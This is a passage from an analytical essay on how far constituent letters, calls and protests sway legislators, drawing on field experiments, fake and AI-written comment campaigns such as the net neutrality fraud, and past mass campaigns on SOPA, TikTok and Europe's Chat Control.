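Citing a study therefore seems worthwhile, but the reported benefit was that the writer seemed more knowledgeable. Whether an official takes a letter as a sign of wider opinion depends on whether the writer seems similar to other constituents, and someone who cites papers on AI alignment could well seem less typical. The researchers found no sign that a citation had this effect, at least on the minimum wage. They also asked for ratings of an invented email, so their results don't show whether a citation would change a vote.

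Protests give legislators similar information about the public, but more visibly. For *Demonstrating Power* (2017), Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave showed Belgian politicians television news reports of a demonstration, varying its size and how united, committed and respectable the protesters appeared. The reports affected how important politicians considered the issue, what position they took and what they intended to do about it. The size of the demonstration and the protesters' unity had the most effect.

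One possible reason that numbers mattered to these politicians but not in Michigan is that a news report tells them whether a crowd is large or small, while an office that receives 22 calls has no obvious way to judge whether that is a lot. For people writing about AI, the finding about unity may be more useful. If ten letters ask for ten different things, from a ban on deepfakes to a treaty on superintelligence, a legislator can agree that people are worried and still not know what would satisfy them.

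### How many people will write

The experiments in New Hampshire and Michigan depended on campaigns that could find willing constituents in the right districts. People's Vote had 119,362 suitable supporters on its mailing list and randomly assigned four-fifths to receive one of four emails asking them to write to their MP. Within a week, about 3.5% of those emailed had written through the campaign's website, compared with 0.1% of the control group. Nearly all who wrote did so in the first three days.

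Turnbull-Dugarte and colleagues estimate that this produced 3,344 extra emails to 346 MPs, about nine or ten per MP. They found no sign that people had merely switched from WriteToThem, a popular website for contacting MPs. The researchers had registered their analysis in advance, though one of them worked for the campaign at the time. They did not measure whether any MP changed position.

At the same response rate, an AI group that wanted fifty emails to one legislator would need about 1,400 supporters in that constituency. A national mailing list of 100,000 people may not contain that many in any single district. AI groups might get a better response by telephone or at local meetings, but at a much higher cost per person.

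It made no difference on average whether the email told supporters that their MP disagreed with them or that time was short. Previous donors were more likely to write when they learned that their MP disagreed, while other supporters were, if anything, less likely to. The emails also had more effect in areas that had voted more heavily to leave the European Union. An MP there would have received more mail from people who disagreed with most of their neighbours, which makes the mail a poor guide to local opinion.

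Asking supporters to recruit friends also changes who writes. In Page and Ruebeck's climate experiments, an invitation from a Democrat raised the share of conservatives who emailed Congress by 2.1 percentage points, compared with 5.8 points for liberals. Senders also had mixed motives. Emailing rose by 16 points among Democrats who could invite others, but most of that rise also occurred when the others would hear about the email too late to act on it. Only about 3 points came from the hope of getting more people to write. Wanting to be seen to act is a good reason to send a letter, but it makes the letter a weaker sign of concern about the issue.

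### From two state experiments to Congress

In *Writing Your Representatives*, Michael Dickens uses the New Hampshire and Michigan results to estimate how many messages it takes to change the outcome of a vote. His formula has three parts:

chance of changing the outcome per message = change in votes per message × number of legislators × chance that a 1% change in votes flips the outcome

He estimated the last part from records of past votes in Congress, and used smaller effects than the two experiments found. His median estimate is that it takes 17,000 messages to change one outcome in Michigan, with a 90% interval from 6,200 to 130,000. For Congress, the median is 2.2 million, with an interval from 810,000 to 17 million.

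The units in the formula work only if one divides by the number of legislators, because each message reaches just one of them. For example, if 22 calls make a legislator 12 percentage points more likely to vote yes, each call adds about 0.55 points. With 148 legislators, one call raises the expected share of yes votes by about 0.0037 points. If a one-point shift changes the outcome of 1.6% of votes, one call has about a 1 in 17,000 chance of changing the outcome.

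The total depends heavily on how many of the 22 calls were necessary. If three would have had the same effect, each was worth about seven times as much, and the total falls from 17,000 to about 2,300. Dividing the effect by 65 calls instead raises the total to about 50,000. All three totals fit the Michigan data, because support was about the same at 22 calls and at 65.

Making 17,000 calls would not necessarily secure the outcome, because that is 115 calls for each Michigan legislator, far more than the experiment tested, and the later calls may have no effect. Dickens says the model applies only to campaigns of normal size. His example is 19,000 messages to Congress, which would have about a 1% chance of changing the result.

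To extend the Michigan result to Congress, he scaled up the number of messages by population and then doubled it, because Congress is more prominent and probably receives more mail per person. Nobody has tested whether influence declines in proportion to population. He points out that Michigan has about seven times as many people as New Hampshire and that Michigan legislators received about seven times as many messages. But the researchers chose the number of calls in Michigan, so this doesn't show that seven times as many were needed.

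One could also scale the number of messages by district size. A Michigan state representative has about 90,000 constituents, so 22 calls are roughly one for every 4,100 people. Matching that ratio in a US House district would take about 185 calls, and matching the New Hampshire ratio would take about 650 emails. Either number would be noticeable in an office that gets a few thousand messages a week, but it is unclear whether it would have the same effect on a member with a large staff and a party line to follow.

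Dickens's cost estimates have even wider ranges. His median estimate for changing an outcome in Congress is $58 million, with a 90% interval from $4 million to $500 million. The medians are $440,000 for Michigan and $3.1 million for California. Most of the cost is volunteers' time, which he values at about $26 a message, assuming that volunteers earn more than average and write their own letters. Form letters would take about a tenth of the time but would probably have less effect.

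The intervals cover uncertainty about the numbers in the model and would be wider if they also covered the chance that the model is wrong. For example, the model assumes that a shift of a few points is equally likely on every vote. In Congress, party leaders often press their members hardest on close votes, so letters may have the least effect where a few votes would matter. The model also assumes that a vote is scheduled, but most bills never get one.

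The estimate can still rule out extreme claims. Even on fairly generous assumptions, a few hundred letters to Congress are very unlikely to decide a vote. Sending them is therefore justified only if the stakes are high enough to warrant a small chance of changing the result, or if the letters have some lesser effect. The state figures are more encouraging, but they rest on one bill in each of two states.

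### Would the same thing happen with AI?

Bergan expects smaller effects on more publicised and polarising issues. Bullying received little coverage in Michigan and the parties had not taken clear positions, although some Republicans suspected that the bill was a way to promote gay rights. AI looked more like this before the news covered it regularly and the parties argued about it. A state bill on a narrow question, such as whether AI companies must report safety incidents, may still resemble the bullying bill if few legislators have heard of it.

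The requests were also unusually simple. The Michigan callers asked for a yes vote on a bill about to come to the floor, and legislators could easily see what it would do. Letters on extinction risk often ask a legislator to take the subject seriously or to support an international agreement. She can do the first without changing anything, and she has little control over the second. Smoking and bullying also had identifiable victims, unlike extinction risk.

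Opponents would probably respond. There was little other campaigning on the Michigan bill, though at least one conservative Christian group opposed it. An AI company that noticed calls were changing votes could arrange calls from its own employees and customers. The experiments measured the effect of one side organising constituents while the other mostly didn't, and they did not test whether the effect lasted beyond the bill.

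AI campaigners could run a better test themselves. A group with supporters across the United States could randomly choose half of the House members and ask their constituents to write urging them to cosponsor the same bill. If one member in ten would have cosponsored without letters, an experiment on all 435 members would have about a two-in-three chance of detecting an effect of 8 percentage points, but less than a one-in-five chance of detecting an effect of 3 points. The group would have to avoid lobbying the other half until the experiment ended, even if that half included members it most wanted to persuade.

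## Form letters, fake letters and letters written by AI

In the New Hampshire and Michigan experiments, every message came from a real constituent who had agreed to send it. Congressional staff often doubt that this is true of their own mail. In a 2005 survey by the Congressional Management Foundation, half of staff believed that campaigns sent identical form messages without the named constituents' knowledge or consent, and another quarter were unsure. Only 3% thought identical form letters sent by post would have "a lot" of influence on an undecided member, compared with 44% for personal letters. Most staff (89%) wanted a way to distinguish messages that constituents had sent themselves from those that a campaign had generated from a list.

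Some of this suspicion is probably misplaced, since people forget having clicked a button. But form messages have become so cheap to send that their number means little, even when every sender is real. The political scientist John Cluverius says the costs of grassroots lobbying have flattened. Once a group has a mailing list and a web form, its ten-thousandth email costs hardly more than its tenth, so a large batch may show only that the group has a long list.

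Samantha McDonald, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, surveyed the junior staff who handle this mail. The foundation cites her study in *More Research Demonstrates the Ineffectiveness of Mass Email Campaigns to Congress* to support its view that identical form emails are becoming less effective. It also warns that her findings can't be applied to senior staff, and discloses that she did some of the work from its offices. Her study is probably the research behind LegBranch's discouraging account, so the two shouldn't count as separate evidence. The foundation's own surveys don't show a steady decline, since staff rated form emails slightly higher in 2015 than in 2010.

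Organisers reply that offices still count form letters, and some do. A former congressman from New York, writing in The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*, recalls that his briefing memos usually included a tally of constituents' emails and calls on the coming vote. He says his staff could fairly easily recognise automated messages, but he doesn't say whether they left them out of the tally. If staff counted them, a group that sent no form letters risked a memo showing, say, 2,000 messages for its opponents and none for itself. Both sides therefore have a reason to keep sending form letters, even if the member learns almost nothing from the totals.

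### Fake comments and letters on net neutrality

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal the net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. Four years later Letitia James, New York's Attorney General, concluded that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*).

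Broadband for America, an industry group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, had spent $4.2 million on a campaign that generated more than 8.5 million of the fakes. According to internal documents, it wanted to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. Half a million fake letters also went to Congress. That would be about 930 for each of its 535 members if they were spread evenly, or roughly a week's mail for one of the less busy House offices.

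On the other side, a 19-year-old college student used automated software to submit 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality under fake names, and investigators could not trace another 1.6 million, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021).

The industry's campaign had hired six lead generators, companies that collect and sell people's contact details. They were supposed to recruit real commenters with prizes such as gift cards, but made up the responses instead. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign* describes one chain of contractors, which ran from Broadband for America through a political consultancy and a second company to a small advertising firm in California. The firm claimed that its advertisements had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to comment, but it had copied about 1.4 million names from a stolen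 database dumped online, and most of the rest from its own work on an earlier FCC proceeding. Another company used a text-generation program to write over a million comments, as ITPro's *Most comments in FCC net neutrality consultation were reportedly fake* reports, so automated writing was part of the problem well before ChatGPT.

The fake comments cost about 50 cents each, while Dickens puts the cost of a volunteer's own letter at about $26. Fraud was also fairly safe for those who benefited. James found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of it directly, though the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs. Three lead generators paid $4.4 million. Two of them, Fluent and React2Media, had used the same methods on lawmakers and other agencies, according to Route Fifty's *3 Companies Settle Over Millions of Fake Comments* (2021). Three more lead generators agreed in 2023 to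 pay a total of $615,000, based on amounts in Insurance Journal (2023).

The comments were easy to recognise as a group because so few were original. Only 6% were unique, and seven texts made up 38% of the total, according to *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, a Brookings article by Cornell political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner. A language model can word every message differently, which removes that clue.

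### An experiment on 7,100 legislators

In 2020, Kreps and Kriner had already run a field experiment to test whether legislators would notice that letters were written by AI. They used GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released before ChatGPT. Students wrote a left-wing and a right-wing letter on each of six issues: gun control, reproductive rights, policing, taxes, health and education. Kreps and Kriner gave GPT-3 these 12 letters as examples and had it write 100 new ones for each position on each issue, according to Blackwood (2023), *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails*.

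They invented the senders by combining common first names from Social Security records with common surnames from the census. Gothamist's *Politicians can't tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* (2023) explains that, to avoid spam filters, they first phoned about 30 legislators' offices to ask how many emails arrived in a week, then sent one every other day. They sent 32,398 emails to more than 7,100 state legislators, or four or five each, some written by the students and some by GPT-3.

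Legislators replied to 17.3% of the student letters and 15.4% of the AI letters. The difference of 1.9 percentage points was statistically significant, with a 95% range of roughly 1 to 3 points. It varied by issue:

| Issue | Replies to AI letters compared with student letters |
|---|---|
| Gun control | Virtually the same |
| Health | Virtually the same |
| Education | Slightly more, but not statistically significant |
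| Policing, reproductive rights, taxes | Fewer, by about 4 percentage points |

The Brennan Center puts the average gap on the last three issues at 2 points, but Kreps and Kriner put it at 4 in their Brookings article, which fits the overall result better. The overall gap was 1.9 points, so if the first three issues contributed almost nothing, the last three must average nearly 4. Each issue had only about 5,400 emails, so rates that looked the same could still have differed by a couple of points.

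Kreps and Kriner treated a reply as a sign that the office found the letter credible. But the students weren't constituents of these legislators either, so the experiment compared two kinds of fake letter. It found that GPT-3 could pose as a constituent almost as well as a student could. It didn't test whether offices can tell fake constituents from real ones, and real ones might have received many more replies. Some legislators said afterwards that they had ignored emails whose writers didn't identify themselves as local, and a few knew their districts so well that they had ignored any name they didn't recognise. Neither group had been fooled by the students or by GPT-3.

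Other legislators relied on the writing. One from a poorer district said that his constituents "write like they talk" and that the AI letters were too formal. One email came from "Rebecca Johnson", who described herself as a single father. The legislator who received it agreed with her about guns, asked whether Rebecca was really her name and requested a meeting. Requesting a meeting was sensible, because an invented constituent can't attend one. A member of the US House has far too many constituents to recognise their names and has to rely on such checks much more than these legislators do.

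A reply is also a poor measure of influence, because an office can send a stock answer to a letter that nobody there takes seriously. The researchers did not measure whether any legislator changed a vote or revised an estimate of local opinion.

The experiment deceived state legislators and took up their time, and many of them have other jobs and little or no staff. At those rates, legislators and their staff sent about 5,300 replies to people who did not exist. Daniel Linville, a member of the West Virginia House of Delegates, objected to this in *There Probably Needs to Be a Law* (Erickson 2023) and said he couldn't get the researchers to answer his questions. The university had given the design an extra ethics review. The New Republic reports that the researchers told all the legislators about the deception afterwards, but Gothamist reports that they told only some.

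Critics made similar complaints about an email experiment on British MPs during the pandemic. Campbell and Bolet (2021), who ran it, argue in *Measuring MPs' Responsiveness* that such studies need an important question, no adequate alternative method and a minimal burden on offices. Zittel et al. (2021), in *Should We Conduct Correspondence Study Field Experiments with Political Elites?*, also judge them worth pursuing despite the trade-offs. Kreps and Kriner have a good case on the first two conditions, since a legislator who knows about the test will look for fakes. The third is harder to judge. Five emails are a small burden for any one office, but a legislator who learns that they were fake may trust the next real letter less.

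### What has changed since 2020

Today's public models are far better than GPT-3, and the Brennan Center notes that many of the mistakes that gave its letters away are becoming rarer. John Kaehny of the watchdog group Reinvent Albany told Gothamist that a campaign could take real names from a voter list or a marketing database. It could also have a model add a plausible local detail to each letter. The gap of 1.9 points would probably be smaller with a current model, if it existed at all. Offices may also reply less often to every kind of email now that they are more suspicious.

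AI affects personal letters most, because offices used to be able to separate them from form letters by looking for repeated text. If campaigns had AI reword every form letter, the whole inbox would look personal. In an office that gets 1,000 messages a week, ten real letters about AI risk would then make up 1% of the mail that looks personal, down from between 3% and 10%.

Kreps herself thinks people can exaggerate the change. She told Blackwood that the move from letters to email was "a lot bigger" than the move from online templates to GPT-3, and that democratic institutions would adapt again. She may be right about campaigns' costs, which were already close to zero. But personal emails still looked different from form emails, and AI removes that difference.

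Software that detects AI text could restore some of the difference. In their Brookings article, Kreps and Kriner put the accuracy of such tools at close to 90%. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) cites a more recent analysis by Jaeho Lee of the research group Epoch AI, who found that detectors rarely flag human writing but sometimes miss AI text that imitates real authors. However, a legislator mainly needs to know whether a constituent holds the view in the letter, and even a perfect detector couldn't establish that. It would flag a sincere letter from a constituent who had used a chatbot to tidy up her English, and pass a fake one that a consultant had written himself and signed with a dead person's name.

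### Real names without consent

Several recent cases of fake mail may not have involved AI. In April 2026 several New York state legislators reported receiving between 300 and 5,000 emails each in favour of the governor's plan to limit what crash victims can claim from car insurers. The emails came from Citizens for Affordable Rates, a group that had spent more than $8 million of Uber's money on the issue, according to Streetsblog's *Talk About Insurance Fraud!*. One was in the name of Leslie Jenkins, who died in 2015. Others were in the names of living people who said they had never sent them, or who opposed the plan. The group blamed "technical anomalies", and Uber said it hadn't known about the problem.

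State Senator Andrew Gounardes's office was at first unaware of any fake emails. When a reporter asked, his spokesman found one in less than half an hour. The office had already answered it, and the constituent had written back to ask how their name had got onto it.

Fake letters can also damage the cause they are meant to help. In 2025 Idaho legislators received emails urging them to repeal the state's tax on groceries, signed with the names and addresses of real constituents. Finney reported for the public television programme *Idaho Reports* that several legislators knew the supposed senders, asked them, and learned that they had not sent the emails. Camille Blaylock, a Republican senator who supported the repeal, told colleagues that the emails "give me pause" about backing it that year. The group behind the campaign rejected the accusation in a fundraising message to its supporters.

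AI is more clearly involved in a Californian case. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which covers more than 17 million people, was considering rules to phase out gas-powered appliances. It received more than 20,000 comments against the rules through CiviClick, a company that advertises itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform", according to a Los Angeles Times story carried by Government Technology. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant with ties to the gas industry, has taken credit for the campaign. Planning Magazine reported that the board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5.

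Agency staff then contacted a small sample of the people named. Only five replied, and three of them said they knew nothing about the comments. CiviClick denies sending any email without consent or using AI to fabricate messages. Five replies are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 comments were fake, and people who had never heard of the campaign may have been more likely to reply. It is also unclear whether the comments decided the vote, but two members changing sides would have reversed it. Some state lawmakers have asked California's Attorney General to investigate. CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026) describes similar concerns in the San Francisco Bay Area, where a business-backed group emailed air regulators through another platform that uses AI.

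Federal agencies also receive fake comments. Bloomberg examined nearly 12,000 comments supporting a proposed rule on retirement accounts and found some in the names of dead people, according to Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026). Until September 2026, a sender could also inflate the public count of comments on a federal rule without writing more of them, because the government's website asked how many people a comment represented and added whatever number the sender typed, up to 999,999. News reports gave 500,000 comments on one rule about research grants when the real number was about 164,000, according to *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* by Marcum and Haddad (2026), who had exposed the flaw.

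Agencies have some protection. Marcum and Paine (2026) explain in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the law requires agencies to consider the substance of the arguments in comments, but not how many comments they receive. Legislators can't ignore numbers so easily, because they want to know how many voters care.

### When AI helps a real person write

A constituent who asks a chatbot to turn her worries into a letter still has those worries, and her legislator should count her. The help may matter most to people who write slowly, have a disability or speak English as a second language. If the constituent reads the letter, agrees with it and sends it herself, she hasn't deceived anyone about her opinion, though she may have misled the legislator about how much effort she made.

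When letters are easier to write, a larger share of concerned constituents write, so each letter represents fewer who stay silent. Complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had risen fivefold by September 2026, and Chen (2026), in *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold*, attributes this to ordinary people filing with AI's help. Other things may have contributed, but if easier writing explained the whole rise, each complaint would now represent a fifth as many dissatisfied customers as before. Even if none of her mail is fake, a legislator could overestimate concern about AI by a similar factor if she divides the number of letters she receives by the share of concerned constituents who wrote in 2020.

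Real constituents already had quick tools for writing letters before ChatGPT became popular. Resistbot, a service for writing to American officials, advertises letters in under two minutes, according to *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* (Fu, Newman and colleagues, 2023). AI-risk groups that offer their supporters such tools will get more letters sent, but each letter will be weaker evidence. They could reduce this problem by having the tool ask people for their own reasons and experiences instead of supplying the argument.

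### AI on the receiving end

Offices can use the same technology to answer letters. In 2023 the House offered 40 ChatGPT licences, fewer than one for every ten members. In an experiment that year, Kreps and Maurice Jakesch asked people how much they would trust a legislator after reading different replies. The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* (2023) reports that generic replies did badly and that replies drafted by AI with human oversight did better. Such replies would make constituents happier without necessarily making the office better informed. In the worst case, AI writes both the letter and the reply, and no one in the office thinks about AI policy.

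Using AI to sort letters may be more useful to campaigners. In her testimony to the Committee on House Administration, Noveck said that AI tools can remove duplicates, group messages by theme and pick out points of disagreement among thousands of comments in minutes. The British government estimates that a consultation with 30,000 responses used to take 25 analysts three months. Brazil's Senate, which received 69,000 questions from citizens for committee hearings in 2024, has begun using AI to summarise and group them. Noveck proposed trials for Congress, and Ward told the same hearing that some offices still analysed their mail by hand.

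A good sorting tool could recover the writers' reasons and requests, which offices now lose when they log a letter as "Pro H.R. X". But it would also group letters that make the same argument in different words. Five hundred AI-written versions of one letter would become a single theme in the summary, and so might fifty letters from people who reached the same conclusion independently. The letter count for each theme would be informative only if the office had also checked who sent the letters.

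### Evidence that is still hard to fake

A constituent's name and address on a letter are no longer much evidence that the constituent wrote it. The fake letters in New York and Idaho carried real constituents' names, and the net neutrality contractors took names from a stolen database. A reply from the named sender is better evidence. If staff phone ten senders chosen at random and all ten confirm that they wrote, the office can be about 95% confident that fewer than 26% of the batch is fake. The calls would take perhaps an hour, and an organiser who expects them has good reason to keep records of each sender's consent.

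Confirming that a sender exists doesn't show how much she cares. To judge that, an office needs evidence that still takes effort to produce, and AI has reduced the effort more for some kinds than for others. Local detail used to require knowledge of the district, but a model can now supply the name of a school or a factory. A detail is still useful if staff can check it, as when a teacher says where she works and what has happened in her classroom. Calling takes a person more effort than emailing, though some observers told Gothamist they feared campaigns would use cloned voices to leave hundreds of voicemails. A caller who can answer an unexpected question is more convincing than a recording.

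Visits remain the hardest to fake, because someone has to come to the office. Repeated contact also helps, because it shows that a constituent's concern has lasted. For example, she might write in March, answer the office's follow-up question in April and come to a town hall in June. Kriner expects legislators to rely more on town halls and district polls as fake mail becomes more common. These measure different things, because town halls attract the people who feel most strongly, while most of the people a poll reaches don't feel that strongly.

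If offices give weight only to these signals, people with less time, money or confidence will lose influence. In Neblo's survey, most respondents already found it difficult to let members know where they stood on an issue, and only people with postgraduate education were evenly divided on whether contacting an office was easy. A software engineer who works from home can visit a district office on a weekday afternoon more easily than a care worker on shifts. This would also favour AI companies, which can pay employees to travel. The letters that offices still counted would be better evidence that their writers cared, but the writers would be even less typical of the district.

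An office could avoid some of these problems by inviting constituents to give their views. Neblo and his colleagues have spent nearly two decades testing online town halls with ordinary constituents. They report that previously disengaged people prepare, attend and contribute more than those who already call the office, and that 94% of participants would do it again. An office that invited a random sample of its constituents to discuss AI would hear from people who would never have written, and it would know how many people it had invited.

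## Earlier mass campaigns on technology laws

Legislators' offices can't easily dismiss millions of real people who write and call about one bill on the same day. In January 2012, a protest of this kind helped to stop two copyright bills, and campaigners have been trying to repeat it ever since. Three later campaigns had very different results: a long fight over net neutrality, TikTok's attempt to avoid a forced sale, and a European campaign against scanning private messages for child abuse material.

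### The blackout of January 2012

The Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House and the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) in the Senate were meant to stop foreign websites from selling pirated films and music and counterfeit goods to Americans. They would have cut those sites off from American search engines, advertisers and payment companies, and early versions would have made internet providers block the sites' addresses. The film and record industries wanted the bills, but technology companies, free-speech groups and many engineers thought they would lead to censorship and make the internet less secure.

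PIPA had sponsors from both parties and passed its Senate committee without opposition in 2011. Senate leaders scheduled the bill's first vote in the full Senate for 24 January 2012.

On 18 January the English-language Wikipedia closed for 24 hours and asked American readers to contact Congress. Google put a black bar over its logo and collected 4.5 million signatures on a petition. More than 8 million people looked up their representatives through Wikipedia, and about 3 million emailed Congress. Lawmakers reportedly collected the names of more than 14 million people who had contacted them to protest. These figures overlap, and the organisers supplied most of them. Even 3 million people would average about 6,900 per House district, or between one and seven weeks' usual mail.

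The news organisation ProPublica's public list of the positions of members of Congress showed 80 supporters and 31 opponents before the blackout, and 65 supporters and 101 opponents the day after. The number of supporters fell by only 15, so at least 55 of the 70 new opponents had previously taken no public position. Senator Marco Rubio, who had co-sponsored PIPA, withdrew his support, citing "legitimate concerns" about the bill. Lamar Smith, SOPA's sponsor, had called the blackout a publicity stunt, but on 20 January he said he took the critics seriously and postponed further work on his bill. Senate leaders also postponed the vote on PIPA, and Congress revived neither bill.

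Both bills were in some trouble before the blackout. Senator Ron Wyden had been holding up PIPA for months and had offered an alternative that technology companies liked. In the week before the blackout, the two main sponsors backed away from blocking web addresses, and the White House said it would not support a law that reduced freedom of expression or made the internet less secure. Some weaker bill might still have passed. Without the blackout, it is hard to explain why so many members came out against the bills in a single day.

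The emails may not have been the only reason members retreated. Technology companies had lobbied against PIPA in 2011 without winning a single vote in committee. In January 2012 they took the issue to people who used their websites every day, and showed members that they could do so again before an election. Members therefore had two reasons to retreat, angry voters and an industry that could reach those voters whenever it liked, and the timing doesn't show which mattered more. Chris Dodd, who ran the film industry's trade association, called the website shutdown "an abuse of power". If most members had agreed with him, they could have dismissed the emails as Google's work.

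### Net neutrality under different majorities

Many of the same companies and groups campaigned for net neutrality. The telecoms regulator, the FCC, made the main decisions. The president appoints its five commissioners and chooses the chair, and no more than three can belong to one party.

In January 2014 a federal court struck down most of the FCC's net neutrality rules. Tom Wheeler, the agency's Democratic chair, proposed a replacement that might have let internet providers charge websites for faster delivery. Campaigners asked him to regulate providers more like telephone companies instead, which would give stricter rules a firmer legal basis. The comedian John Oliver urged his television audience to comment, and the FCC received nearly 4 million comments. It adopted the stricter approach in February 2015.

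Wheeler said the FCC had listened to the public and adjusted its approach. But President Obama had publicly asked for the stricter rules in November 2014, which explains the result at least as well as the public comments do. The comments were also less one-sided than people remember. By the Sunlight Foundation's count, opponents outnumbered supporters in the second round, helped by form letters from a conservative group.

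Campaigners kept up the pressure for years, and the results followed the party in charge:

| Date | Who decided | Party in control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | FCC | Democratic | Adopted strict rules, 3–2 |
| December 2017 | FCC | Republican | Repealed them, 3–2 |
| May 2018 | Senate | Republican | Voted to restore them, 52–47 |
| 2018 | House | Republican | Never voted on restoring them |
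| April 2019 | House | Democratic | Voted to restore them, 232–190; the Senate never voted |
| April 2024 | FCC | Democratic | Restored them, 3–2; a court struck them down in January 2025 |

Public opinion can't explain the FCC's repeal of net neutrality rules. In a University of Maryland survey in December 2017, 83% of respondents, including 75% of Republicans, opposed the repeal after reading arguments from both sides. Fake messages made the FCC's comment count unreliable, but Ryan Singel of Stanford identified about 800,000 comments that people seemed to have written themselves, and 99.7% of those opposed the repeal. Ajit Pai, the FCC's Republican chair, said the number of comments mattered less than their substance. That view helped his case for repeal, but it is also roughly what the law requires of agencies.

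The Senate vote is better evidence that pressure can matter. The Congressional Review Act lets Congress cancel a recent agency decision by simple majority and lets 30 senators force a vote, so Republican leaders couldn't prevent one. By January 2018, all 49 senators in the Democratic caucus and one Republican, Susan Collins, had declared support. Campaigners needed one more vote and got two, from Lisa Murkowski and John Kennedy. Kennedy called his decision close and mentioned people's distrust of their cable companies. His explanation fits constituent pressure, but he might have shared that distrust without any letters.

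House leaders used their power to refuse a vote. Supporters tried to force one with a discharge petition but fell nearly 40 signatures short. Mike Coffman, who represented a competitive district near Denver, was the only Republican to sign, and he still lost his seat that November. Most of his colleagues evidently thought they could ignore a policy that was popular but decided few people's votes.

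### TikTok asks its users to call

In March 2024 the House was considering a bill to make the Chinese company ByteDance sell its video app, TikTok, or lose access to the American market. Supporters feared that the Chinese government could demand users' data or influence what Americans saw.

On the evening of 6 March 2024, TikTok began showing users a notice that warned of a "total ban", asked for their postal code, and told them to call their representative. The next afternoon, the House Energy and Commerce Committee voted 50 to 0 for the bill (Axios, *Furious Congress plows forward with TikTok bill after user revolt*, 2024). Nobody published a total for the calls. Representative Chip Roy spoke of "thousands" (Fox Business, *Congress getting ‘thousands’ of phone calls from youth after TikTok bill*), and aides in several offices told Semafor that they were getting flooded with calls (*TikTok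 campaign against ban backfires*, 2024).

Most of the callers were presumably real, and many were constituents, but legislators took the calls as evidence for the bill. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the committee, said the campaign "only exposed the degree" to which TikTok could manipulate people, according to Techdirt's *When Viral Advocacy Fails*. Mike Gallagher, one of the bill's authors, called the talk of an outright ban "an outright lie" and said TikTok had misled its users, because the app could stay if ByteDance sold it. A senior Republican aide told Axios that members were "livid about all the calls and misinformation". A senior Democratic aide said the office had turned off its phones and might be missing calls from people who urgently needed help.

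A member could reasonably have given the calls little weight even if she trusted TikTok. The company claimed 170 million American users. If one in a thousand had called, each House member would have received about 390 calls, enough to jam an office's phones. Calling also took very little effort, and some callers knew little about the bill. Techdirt quotes staffers who dismissed them as pranksters, or as people who "spend their whole day on the app".

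The calls did more damage to TikTok's cause than ordinary form letters because they supported the argument for the bill. Its supporters argued that a company under foreign influence could turn Americans' attention to its own political ends, and TikTok then got thousands of Americans to phone Congress overnight. The more people it got to call, the more the campaign supported that argument. SOPA's supporters had also complained about Google's power, but that was no reason to pass a law on piracy.

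The ACLU, a civil liberties group that opposed the bill on free-speech grounds, took the same calls as confirmation that TikTok was a vital place for people to express themselves. Both interpretations could be right, since people can sincerely care about an app even when it has just told them what to say.

It is less certain that the calls backfired by winning votes for the bill. Axios thought the unanimous vote reflected some members' anger. But Representative Bob Latta said in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Members Lead on Protecting Americans’ Data and National Security* (2024) that the House had been working on the issue for over a year. Many members had therefore probably made up their minds before the calls. Those who already supported the bill also had good reason to say that the calls had made them more determined. The calls clearly failed to stop the bill, which the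 full House passed by 352 to 65 six days later.

Fortune (2024) reported that the bill's prospects in the Senate were unclear. In April congressional leaders put a revised version into a foreign aid package, which made it much harder to oppose, and President Biden signed it. Donald Trump had tried to force a sale in 2020 but by then opposed a ban. After returning to office in 2025 he repeatedly delayed enforcement, which helped TikTok more than the calls to Congress had.

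### Europe's Chat Control

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law, which critics call Chat Control, to make messaging services search for child abuse material. It would cover even end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. The user's own phone would have to check images, videos and links before encrypting them, according to heise online's *Minister of Justice*.

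An EU law generally needs the agreement of both the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote. Parliament had rejected scanning encrypted messages in 2023. In the Council, a minority made up of Germany, Poland, Austria and the Netherlands blocked the plan. According to heise online's *Spahn*, the blockade would have ended if any one of them had dropped its opposition.

Denmark took over the Council's rotating presidency in July 2025 and revived the proposal. A Danish software engineer who gives his name only as Joachim was embarrassed by this and frustrated by how hard it was to tell politicians so. He built and paid for Fight Chat Control, a website that tracks governments' positions and helps people email their representatives.

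Nobody knows how many emails the site produced, because messages go out through each user's own email program and the site keeps no record. By mid-September one German Green member of the European Parliament (MEP) had received thousands of emails on the subject (Freund (2025), in *Positioning on Chat-Control*). Germany has 96 MEPs, and one person can write to all of them, so adding up the emails they received would greatly exaggerate the number of writers. Freund's party group already opposed mass scanning, so the emails may have led him to publish his position without changing it.

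Some people wrote their own letters. One citizen told two committees of the Danish parliament, Folketinget, that the plan might violate the Danish constitution's protection of private correspondence. Writing such a letter takes more work than clicking a button, and this one gave the committees a legal argument they could check.

Germany's decision was the important one. In a text in the Bundestag lobby register, campaigners told supporters that the government would settle its position within days, before a Council vote planned for 14 October, and urged them to put pressure on politicians immediately. Members of the German parliament and government received many letters, and a petition gathered more than 300,000 signatures within days, according to Jungle World. Ministers and their staff were astonished, and some said privately that they didn't know who had started the campaign (Steiner, in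 *Chat control*).

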